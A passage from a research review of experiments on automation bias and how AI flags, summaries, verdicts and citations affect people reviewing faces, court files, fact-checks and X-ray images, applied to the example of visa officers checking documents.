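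The real algorithm was right on all 78 pairs. Hua and colleagues reversed its verdict on six of them, two for each viewing time, which reduced the aid's accuracy to 92.3%. They told participants this figure. The first column of accuracies below follows from the averages they report:

| Viewing time | Accuracy before the verdict | Accuracy after the verdict | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 |
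| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 |

People gained most from the aid when they had the least time. With two seconds instead of ten, their own accuracy was nearly five points lower, but their final accuracy was only about two points lower. As in the Mars-landing experiment, much of the difference in what people had seen for themselves did not show in their final decisions. However, the effect of time on the gain was small, and an earlier version with easier faces found no significant effect. Ten seconds also puts little time pressure on people, who usually decide in five or six when nobody hurries them.

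The aid made people less accurate on the six pairs with wrong verdicts. Compared with their first answers, their accuracy fell by 44% at two seconds of viewing, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The drop was smallest at ten seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant, and two wrong verdicts per viewing time are too few to show whether haste made people more willing to accept errors.

Hua and colleagues also counted how often people switched to the aid's answer. The percentages below are shares of all first answers at each level of confidence, including those that already agreed with the aid:

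| Confidence in the first answer | Switched when the aid was right | Switched when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 7% | 7% |

People switched to the aid's answer when they were unsure, and whether the aid was right made almost no difference. This is a reasonable way to use advice that is usually right, but it meant that people caught few of the aid's mistakes on hard pairs, where they had little evidence of their own. Everyone in this experiment had committed to an answer before seeing the aid's verdict, which some researchers propose as a remedy for automation bias.

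The faces had gone, so participants could not look again to check whether the verdict was plausible, as an officer holding a passport can. This design probably exaggerates how often an officer would accept a wrong verdict. But in the 2024 study by Carragher and colleagues, the faces stayed on the screen and people still accepted nearly half of the wrong verdicts.

Hua's participants also overruled many of the algorithm's correct verdicts. The reported totals imply that their final answers contradicted about one in six correct verdicts, and that these cases made up roughly three quarters of their remaining errors. That proportion is close to the one in the 2024 study, even though the faces were harder and the aid was less accurate.

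### Trust

Carragher and colleagues asked their 160 participants before the aided task whether they trusted the system to help them. The 130 who did gained more from it, with a median improvement of 10 points against about 6 for the 30 who didn't. But they also caught fewer of its mistakes, getting an average of 1.06 of the two pairs with wrong verdicts right, against 1.33 for those who didn't trust it. Without the verdicts, both groups got about 1.55 right on such pairs. This pattern is what one would expect if trust mainly makes people agree with the system more often.

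Mueller and colleagues found no link between trust and accuracy with the algorithm's help. They asked 56 people about their attitudes to AI in general after the task, whereas Carragher and colleagues asked about trust in the particular system beforehand. Carragher's team also compared that trust with people's confidence in their own ability, and this comparison predicted improvement better than trust alone. An agency that surveys its officers' opinions of AI in general might learn very little about how they will use its passport software.

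In the 2024 study, 15 of the 160 participants avoided both failures. They got every pair right with the aid, overruling it only on its two mistakes. They tended to be good at matching faces without help and to trust the system. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that people who were more accurate alone gained a larger share of the improvement open to them. Skill seems to help people judge when to disagree with the system, though other differences between participants could explain the results of either study.

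People with the same score can treat an algorithm's verdicts very differently. In the 2024 study, 37 people scored 95%, the same as the aid. Eight of them had accepted every verdict, so they provided no check on the algorithm. Another eight had caught both of the aid's mistakes but had also overruled two correct verdicts.

Carragher and colleagues suggest that agencies could choose officers who are both skilled and inclined to trust the algorithm. White and colleagues had already recommended selecting officers for their ability to match faces, and the wide range of scores in Sydney supports that. Selecting for trust is riskier. It would probably raise total accuracy but also make officers more likely to accept the algorithm's mistakes, which they are there to catch.

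### From a face to a file

Apart from the Sydney officers, who had no algorithm, the participants were students, paid local volunteers or people recruited online. They faced no consequences for letting an impostor through. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that officers who know what a mistake can lead to might lean less towards "match", and suggest repeating the work with police and border staff. But professional experience did not make the Sydney officers more accurate, and it may not make officers better at using an algorithm either.

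A pair of faces is also much simpler than the accounts clerk's visa file. All the evidence is in the two images, and a participant has to look at them to give an independent answer. In the visa file, the explanation for the salary gap is on a page the officer may never open. The officer therefore has more ways to miss something, but also more ways to check a doubtful flag, such as asking for older bank statements when the salary letter is flagged. Someone who doubts a verdict on two faces can do little except look again.

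The experiments provide the least evidence about comprehension, because deciding whether two faces match involves hardly any of what Endsley calls Level 2 and Level 3, so there is little understanding for a verdict to weaken. They provide only indirect evidence about Level 1. The volunteers in the study by Howard and colleagues could tell faces apart as well with labels as without, which suggests that they were still looking properly. SAGAT-style questions would test this more directly, for example by asking whether the man in the passport photo had a scar or which feature the volunteer had based the decision on.

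## Experiments on case files prepared by AI

Some researchers have tested AI help with court papers and other material longer than pairs of faces, or with claims that take research to check. They measured accuracy, and often time or confidence, but none measured situation awareness.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Court staff still have to check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually nobody else to point out a mistake. Staff there review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend an average of about four minutes on each.

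*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three law students checked each file against written guidelines, taking about 14 minutes each. They found that 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10% the court should have awarded less money, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct before getting the judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none of those six. So unaided review can miss many defects when an officer has four minutes for a file of about 55 pages.

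The researchers then built an assistant that uses GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, to check seven legal requirements. For each requirement it works roughly like this:

1. Software converts the file to text and retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant.
2. The model copies out the quotes and tables it needs from those pages.
3. Software searches the original file for each quote and discards any it cannot find.
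4. The model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining quotes.

The user can click a citation to see the quote highlighted on the original page, and then makes the decision. The third step prevents invented quotes. It can't help if the software failed to retrieve an important page in the first step, although this was rare in the cases the researchers used for development.

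Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, students with the assistant about 94%, and the assistant alone about 93%. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and 25.9% faster. Their small lead over the assistant alone was not statistically significant. Still, they did at least as well as the assistant, whereas people in the face-matching experiments usually did worse than the algorithm helping them.

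The table separates missed defects from false reports for the five requirements that had any defects. The counts follow from the rates in the study, which compared 204 reviews in each group:

| Requirement | Real defects | Found, unaided | Found, with assistant | False reports, unaided | False reports, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
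| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |

In total, missed defects fell from 22 to 14 and false reports from 128 to 70, so most of the gain in accuracy came from students reporting fewer defects that weren't there. That matters to a company whose papers are sound, but the court rejects almost nothing. Its problem is missed defects, so an assistant that mainly prevents false reports would do little to help it.

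Recall, the share of real defects that students found, rose from 0.61 to 0.94 for requests that didn't match the complaint and fell from 0.68 to 0.63 for addresses. The rise amounts to six defects and the fall to one. The six may not all come from different files, because several students reviewed some of the same cases. Worledge and colleagues warn against reading much into such small numbers.

The assistant helped most clearly with requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the balance of the debt, which is mostly help with Level 1. Checking the chain of ownership takes more reasoning, because the reader has to follow the debt from one buyer to the next and see whether a link is missing. On that requirement, neither the improvement in accuracy nor the time saved was statistically significant, and students found three of the six defects with or without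 the assistant. Six defects are too few to prove anything, but we would expect this pattern if quotes supply facts better than they show how the facts are connected.

The assistant was wrong in roughly 100 of about 1,400 decisions. Students caught most of these mistakes, but accepted some of them on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. They did better than the people who accepted nearly half of an algorithm's wrong verdicts on faces, possibly because the students could check a quote in a few seconds. This explanation is only a guess, because the tasks and participants were so different. Students also gained more by following correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

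### Ten minutes and four minutes

The students had more than twice as long per case as court staff. Unaided students spent about 49 seconds on each requirement, or nearly six minutes on all seven. With the assistant they still needed a little over four minutes, about as long as a court attorney has per case. Experienced attorneys would presumably be faster.

A four-minute limit could make the assistant look better, because unaided reviewers might miss more defects. It could also make the assistant look worse, because reviewers using it might accept its recommendations without opening the citations and so catch fewer of its mistakes. In the experiment, the website marked any unfinished requirements as satisfied after ten minutes, so a slow student could miss a defect without having looked for it. This rule probably hurt the unaided group more.

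Both groups also worked from an explicit checklist, which the court doesn't normally use. Participants used the assistant for one session. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to rely on it too much or too little over weeks and months, and they plan a year-long study with the court.

The seven decisions show little about what the students knew of a case as a whole. A student could approve every requirement by checking one quote after another and still be unable to say who had owned the debt before the present company. The researchers could have tested this by closing the file after the last decision and asking the students about the case.

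### Highlights and summaries

The assistant offered quotes, explanations and recommendations together, so the experiment can't show which helped. In *Building a better lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared two simpler forms of pre-processing by having 206 law students work on legal complaints with AI highlighting, an AI summary or no AI. Highlighting cut the students' time by 30% without any measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve the work.

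Perhaps the students didn't trust the summaries enough to skip the complaints, and so read both. That would be disappointing for an agency with a long queue, but good for the reader's awareness of the case. Language models have improved a lot since this experiment, and people might trust a better summary enough not to open the original. They would then save time but miss what they would have noticed in the document. The Home Office has since piloted AI summaries with asylum caseworkers, whose habits are more relevant here than those of law students.

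In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) studied how highlighting affects reading. Highlighting didn't change the share of time participants spent on each section of a legal document, but there were some signs that it changed where and when they looked.

This is mildly reassuring, because people who jumped from one highlight to the next should have spent less time on sections with few highlights. But a reader could spend the usual time on a section and still skip the unhighlighted sentences in it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that searching text and images is tiring, and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted. An officer on the fortieth file of the day is probably more tired than a volunteer reading one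 complaint.

### Evidence without a verdict

Another option is to show people the evidence an AI collects but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on fact-checking. Participants judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, while people working alone averaged 75.1%.

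The checker was much weaker when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the other sentences and concentrated on how to help people with these 280. They gave different groups of paid online volunteers different parts of the checker's output:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
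|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| The same, with confidence added | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Opposing arguments for two verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Evidence without a verdict was the only display that helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Accuracy rose slightly when the AI was wrong, from 61.5% to 64.0%, but this could easily be chance. When the display also included the AI's reasoning and verdict, people gained more from a correct AI but lost accuracy when it was wrong.

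This is probably because people can agree with a verdict without reading the evidence, but have to read a quote to use it. The AI's quotes in the last column may also have been sound in many cases, even though its verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified the AI as right or wrong by its final verdict only.

Search results alone didn't help, so someone still had to pick out the useful passages. The opposing arguments may have failed because that display had about twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored it.

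Showing people the AI's confidence didn't protect them from its errors. This fits poorly with the advice from face-matching research that users should always see the algorithm's similarity score. But a similarity score for two faces differs from a confidence figure for a web search, and people in this experiment saw the figure only for sentences where the AI's confidence was low.

For the accounts clerk's visa file, an evidence-only display could put the salary in the letter, the monthly credits and the passport stamps from Jordan side by side, with no flag or suggested explanation. An officer who saw them together would have a good chance of working out that the clerk had been on half pay. But the AI would include the stamps only if it had already identified them as relevant. Without the stamps, the display would show two salary figures that don't match, which is effectively a flag.

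The benefit also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of volunteers, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and the display with the verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall. Jain and colleagues conclude that the kind of help people need changes with their skill. Officers check files every day, so they may resemble the practised volunteers more than the beginners. If so, evidence-only displays may help them less than the first round suggests, and verdicts may be more likely to reduce their accuracy.

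### Two answers, or only part of the question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, followed this up with a wider range of questions. Some were about long texts, some needed web searches, and others involved spotting deception. The AI, a smaller OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, was 68.9% accurate, compared with 49.9% for the paid volunteers. The researchers again looked for ways to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident.

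One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 of these hard questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where its answer was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. An officer who saw "half pay during leave" above "inflated salary letter" might do the same, giving the order too much influence on the decision.

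The other method split a question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This seemed to work well for questions about long texts, where accuracy rose by 25 points. It failed completely at detecting deception. The AI asked about a conversation's topic, such as gardening, and never asked whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

A divided visa file could go wrong in the same way. Software could have one officer check whether the letter has a signature, another whether the balance is high enough and a third whether the passport is valid. All three could answer correctly, but because nobody has the whole file, nobody would ask whether the clerk's story makes sense, a question that requires most of Level 2.

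These results are preliminary. The 122 questions came from eight sources, so the figure for any one kind of question is based on only a few questions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people who answered the smaller questions could see the AI's answers, so it is hard to say whether this method reduced their reliance on the AI.

### Facts that a summary leaves out

*For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in healthcare, says that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. An officer can check an invented salary in a summary against the letter, but a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to check.

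The best evidence comes from medicine because doctors now use AI systems to listen to consultations and draft the notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of such notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Many companies use a second AI to check the notes, so the researchers tested how well that works. They paired correct notes with versions that differed by one error and measured how often an AI checker gave the flawed version a lower score. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, checkers succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

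Changing the wording of the instructions barely helped. Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions that have definite answers. But the more sensitive of two such methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. An agency that relies on a second AI to check its summaries should expect many missing facts to go undetected.

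People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI drafts containing planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, which suggests that people don't find omissions harder to spot, although they may still have missed many of both.

How easily someone notices an omission probably depends on what they expect to find. A doctor knows that a note should list the patient's allergies, so a blank there looks wrong. A visa officer would notice a summary with no travel dates, but wouldn't expect a particular applicant's file to include a trip to Jordan, so a summary without it would look complete. The officer could list the important facts before reading the summary, as the better AI checkers did. But the list would include the trip only if the officer made it from the documents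 themselves, and the summary was supposed to save the officer from reading those.

A narrow request can lead an AI to omit a serious problem that it would otherwise report. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening problem. Four models reported the second problem almost every time when asked for all clinically significant findings, but mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

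More capable models didn't reliably avoid this. In a smaller test, GPT-5 never mentioned the second problem in its valid answers to the narrow request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely did. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned it, even when told to report only the nodule. Shin invented all the scenarios and used other AI models to score the answers, so the percentages may not apply to real scans, let alone to visa files.

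People make similar mistakes. Shin describes a study in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan. In another, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether a patient had melanoma. This is a problem for pre-processing because the AI and the officer often work on the same narrow question. If an agency asks its AI only whether an applicant's income figures agree, the AI is unlikely to mention the Jordanian stamps, and an officer checking its answer has little reason to look for them. Similarly, neither the court assistant, with its seven requirements, nor the checklist gave students a reason to look for any other problem.

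A second AI with a broader instruction may help. Shin gave another model the original description and the narrow report, and asked it to flag any critical finding that the report had omitted. It recovered the missing finding in all 24 test cases, but also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases where nothing critical was missing. At that rate, an office would get about 1,250 false alerts for every 10,000 sound summaries. The model's success seems to conflict with the poor results from AI checkers of medical notes. One likely reason for the difference is that Shin's missing findings were all life-threatening and came from short descriptions, while the notes came from whole conversations and often lacked something less dramatic. Jordanian stamps in a file of ordinary documents are more like the details missing from the medical notes.

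### Whether explanations help

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies on automation bias from January 2015 to April 2025. They found that explanations, which agencies often hope will make officers less likely to follow an AI blindly, can make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce the bias. The effort people put into checking helped more. Romeo and Conti therefore recommend explanations that encourage users to verify the AI's advice themselves.

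The content of the explanation seems to matter too. Suppose an AI flags the clerk's salary letter and writes that the salary is probably inflated because her employer pays her only half as much. An officer can find this argument convincing without opening a document. If the AI instead links to the letter and the statement, the officer at least knows where to look. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while explanations that helped them check the advice against evidence reduced this reliance. They also cite work showing that a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The fact-checking experiment fits the distinction between arguments and evidence, because people did worse with a wrong AI if they saw its reasoning and verdict, but not if they saw only its quotes.

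The court experiment is weaker evidence for citations than it first appears. No group saw recommendations without citations, so citations may have had little to do with the result. Worledge and colleagues also don't report how often students opened the original pages, and a citation can't help a student who never clicks on it.

An officer who clicks a citation may still check too little. In the clerk's file, a citation for the salary would lead to the line of the letter that gives the figure as 1,100. Clicking it would confirm only that the AI copied the letter correctly. To check whether the letter is true, the officer would need the bank statement and the stamps, which the citation doesn't point to. The transparent displays tested with unmanned vehicles have a similar limit, because they can only show what the system took into account.

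### Experts and paid volunteers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid volunteers with nothing at stake. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that this explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. They compared nine studies that found the bias with four that didn't. In all four studies that didn't find it, experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other nine gave unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, to crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Others gave experts tasks outside their job. The few studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker signs of bias.

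If this is right, experiments with volunteers exaggerate the danger for visa officers, who know their subject and are accountable for their decisions. But the studies differed in many ways besides their participants, and several that found bias had participants make predictions, which are harder to check than facts. The survey's subtotals also don't quite add up to nine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious, and concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

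There is also evidence that experts follow bad advice in their own field. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a colleague. This comparison doesn't show how well the physicians would have done without advice, but the difference is hard to explain if experts simply ignore wrong advice.

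An officer's working conditions may matter as much as expertise. Crowd workers hurry because they are paid by the task, and an officer with a daily quota has a similar reason to. Accountability may encourage an officer to open the documents, but it could also encourage the officer to follow the AI if the agency asks for a written justification only when they disagree with it. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend repeating existing studies with different groups of users. For document work, this could mean giving the same pre-processed files to volunteers and to serving officers, with the officers under their usual time limits.

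## Experiments on delayed flags and planted test cases

An agency could hold back the AI's flags until the officer has read the file, or add known forgeries to the queue so that officers keep looking for them. Most experiments on these two ideas come from breast screening and airport baggage control, where people search X-ray images for rare targets and a computer may mark some of them. The experiments measured how many targets people found and how often they raised false alarms, but none measured situation awareness.

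### Tumours, guns and forgeries

Cancer is about as rare in breast screening as forgeries are in the invented office's unflagged files. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America. In one study he describes, radiologists read 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them with cancer. Wolfe's team also mixed the same 100 cases into a hospital's ordinary work over many months. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during this ordinary work, more than twice the share they missed when half the images showed cancer. The low-prevalence effect therefore persists among specialists doing their own job.

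*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* lists four difficulties for baggage screeners that also apply to detecting forged documents: targets are rare, some are harder to see than others, screeners don't know everything they might have to look for, and one bag may contain several targets. Wolfe adds that people who find one target in an image become more likely to miss a second. An officer who has just confirmed a flag on a payslip might similarly overlook a forged bank statement in the same file.

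The similarity between these tasks and the officer's does not extend to comprehension. Someone who looks in the right place and knows what a tumour or a gun looks like can see it, but a false salary in a letter looks just like a true one, so the officer has to compare the letter with something else. These experiments therefore provide evidence about Level 1 but little about Level 2.

The consequences of a false alarm differ too. Screeners decide within seconds, and *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that a suspicious image leads to a second check, usually a test for traces of explosives and a hand search. A genuine applicant whose bank statement looks suspicious may wait weeks for an enquiry or be refused.

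### Marks at once, on request or after a search

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested when a computer's marks should appear. She ran two experiments with 20 people each, mostly young adults with no training in mammography, and first taught them to recognise tumours. Each person completed two sessions of 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a tumour. A red box surrounded the tumour in 60 of those images and was in the wrong place in 20, while the other 20 had no box. Another 225 boxes appeared on images without cancer. Only about one box in five marked a tumour, and about one in 35 of the images without a box contained one. Kunar placed the boxes herself, so the results don't depend on the quality of detection software in 2022.

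In one session of each experiment, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other session, participants answered before seeing any boxes. In the first experiment, they could then ask to see whether the computer had marked anything. In the second experiment, they always saw the image again with any box, and then gave a final answer.

| Alternative to showing marks at once | Result | Marks at once | Alternative |
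|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on request | Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| Marks on request | False alarms | 30% | 17% |
| Marks after a search | Cancers missed | 29% | 21% |
| Marks after a search | Cancers missed despite a correct box | 6% | 11% |

People who could choose whether to see the computer's marks asked for them on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. They raised fewer false alarms, probably because they never saw most of the misleading marks. But when they asked and the marks were wrong, they raised more false alarms than people who had seen the marks from the start. If an agency put its flags behind a button, busy officers might seldom press it.

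Kunar notes that two earlier studies found benefits from showing the computer's marks on request. In one, by Drew and colleagues, people clicked on a spot to get the computer's opinion of it. They earned points for good results, which may have encouraged them to use this feature. The other study used images in which cancer was common.

Showing the marks after a search reduced misses from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. The benefit came from images where the box was in the wrong place. The averages imply that people missed roughly 41% to 64% of cancers with a misplaced box or no box when the marks appeared immediately, and 26% to 36% when they appeared later. The ranges are wide because the overall figures could give equal weight to every cancer or to each of the three kinds of image. Boxes on healthy images raised false alarms whether they appeared immediately or after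 the search.

The order made no significant difference for tumours with no box. This is disappointing, because an unmarked tumour is the closest equivalent to a forgery in an unflagged file. The results are more encouraging for files where the AI has flagged the wrong document.

It's also unclear why the order helped. People's sensitivity was about the same in both orders, which suggests that they didn't search more thoroughly when there was no box to distract them. Instead, their criterion moved towards answering "cancer". They spent an average of 1.25 seconds on the first look and only half a second on the second, too little for a new search. Kunar thinks that people who had found nothing and then saw a box assumed the computer had detected something they had missed.

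Participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so someone who trusted a misplaced box would have counted as finding the cancer. If this had happened often, false alarms should have risen too, but they didn't. Kunar calls this combination of results puzzling. An officer could similarly be right for the wrong reason by refusing a visa because of a flag on a genuine payslip when the bank statement was the forgery. The agency's statistics would count the refusal as a success.

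People may also search less carefully if they know the computer will check after them. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people covered less of an image in their first search when they expected marks afterwards than when they had no computer aid. Kunar considers her results evidence against this "safety net" objection, but she compared delayed marks with immediate ones, while Du-Crow and colleagues compared delayed marks with unaided review. Both could be right, since people might search better with delayed marks than with immediate ones but still worse than with no aid.

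### Judge first, then see the AI

American regulators already required radiologists to read a mammogram unaided before looking at a computer's marks, and Kunar recommends that order as the default in clinics. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also concludes from earlier work that marks do the most harm when they appear with the image.

Delaying the AI's flags lets an officer first read the file without being steered by them. With no red box around the cash deposit, an officer reading the accounts clerk's visa file has to decide what to look at, and is more likely to get to the passport stamps from Jordan. Recording the officer's first view also lets the agency compare it with the final decision to see how often the AI changed an officer's mind and whether it should have.

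Answering first doesn't protect the final decision, since participants in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment did so and still moved towards wrong verdicts. Mueller and colleagues found that verdicts on earlier items affect the first view, so it may not be entirely independent either.

Officers may also stick to a first answer when they should change it. Kunar's participants missed 11% of correctly boxed cancers when they gave an answer before seeing the boxes, compared with 6% when they saw the boxes at once. She suggests that people look for confirmation of what they have already decided. An agency might reduce this by having officers record facts, such as "salary 1,100 in the letter, credits of 550", before the flags appear and decide afterwards. That seems reasonable, but these experiments didn't test it.

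How much the delay helps also depends on how good the AI is. If miss rates stayed as they were in Kunar's second experiment, the delay would stop reducing misses once the computer correctly boxed somewhere between 75% and 85% of the cancers. It boxed 60% in her experiment, while the AI in the invented office flagged 90% of forged files. So the delay might lose a few detections on ordinary days and gain back more when the AI is failing.

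An agency can hide a flag or a recommendation until the officer has read the documents, but a summary is useless to someone who has just read everything it summarises. An officer who forms a first view from the summary hasn't judged independently of the AI. The agency would also have to hide which queue the AI had put the file in.

The biggest drawback of delaying the flags is reading time, because an officer who judges every file before seeing the flags has to read every file in full. An agency could instead delay the flags for a random tenth of the files. In the invented office, officers would then read 1,000 files in full. About 20 of these would contain forgeries, and the AI would have missed about two of them. This sample would keep officers in practice but be far too small to show whether the AI was getting worse.

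Telling people about the computer's limits takes much less effort. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people found more cancers when they were told the system was fallible. A later study, *The message matters*, explains that they were more likely to search the whole image. It also tested a message saying that an image did or didn't contain cancer, and found that changes to the message affected how many cancers people detected. Such a message resembles a flag on a whole file more closely than a red box does.

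### Known targets among the real ones

Researchers have tried many ways of getting people to find rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that didn't remove the effect: making people wait before they could answer, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. An agency that makes officers keep a file open for at least two minutes should therefore not expect the rule to help much.

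Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. In one block of trials, they saw 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In another block, they saw 250 such displays and 50 extra ones. For some students, all 50 extra displays contained a T and were scattered among the rest. For others, the 50 came in one burst and half contained a T. After each extra display, the computer showed whether there had been a T and circled any that had appeared. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

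The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding real Ts but not real Os. When a fifth of the planted targets were of one kind, detection of that kind improved a little. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which frequent water bottles in simulated baggage did not help people find rare guns.

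Eye tracking in Becker's third experiment suggested a reason. When the display contained planted targets, students looked first at items that resembled the target planted most often, but they didn't look at more of the display. If an office planted only bank statements with misaligned digits, its officers would probably get better at noticing those, but they might pay no more attention to an unusual employer's letter or to a stamp that conflicts with a card payment.

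Becker's fourth experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Across students with and without feedback, detection of the frequently planted target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Students who received feedback found more targets overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. But their lead was not significantly smaller in the block without planted targets, so some of that lead may reflect differences between the two groups. Planted targets seem to work mainly by making people expect to find something.

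### The price in false alarms

If planted targets make people expect more targets, people may also see some that aren't there. Becker's students rarely made this mistake, because a T is unmistakable once someone looks at it. Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result with targets that were harder to recognise.

One experiment compared planted targets with double screening, in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. To keep the workload equal, only one person read each image in the planted-target version, and the time saved went to extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the planted images and got feedback on them. Other participants then reviewed the suspicious images.

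The first experiment used letters on a noisy background. People found more targets but probably also raised more false alarms. The second used fuzzy discs that resembled tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. People again found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and there was no sign of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

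The experiment had only 13 or 14 first readers in each condition, so it could have missed a modest improvement. It also compared one reader with planted targets against a demanding standard, two readers with a third to settle disagreements, and found the two arrangements about equally sensitive. An office where only one officer reads each file might still benefit from planted targets, since it has no second reader to give up.

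For documents, the false alarms matter more than the lack of improvement in sensitivity. If officers in the invented office wrongly suspected 1% of the 9,310 genuine unflagged files, and planted forgeries tripled that rate, another 186 applicants with genuine papers would come under suspicion. The risk is probably greatest for blurred stamps and unfamiliar letterheads, which look doubtful even when genuine, and smallest for contradictions that the officer can check.

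### Which feedback to give

Telling officers after each file whether they were right may make them miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, though their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. The increase in reluctance was significantly larger in studies that gave feedback after every item.

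This is probably because nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An officer who hears "correct, genuine" after each of 200 files in a row learns how rare forgeries are. Caruso and colleagues cite similar results from other tasks, including a face-matching study in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback.

Feedback on planted targets has the opposite effect, because it tells people about targets that were there. Wolfe found that a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people in a later block with few targets and no feedback. According to Chen and Howe, this benefit wears off within a few dozen images, so an office would need to repeat the practice or scatter the planted cases through the day.

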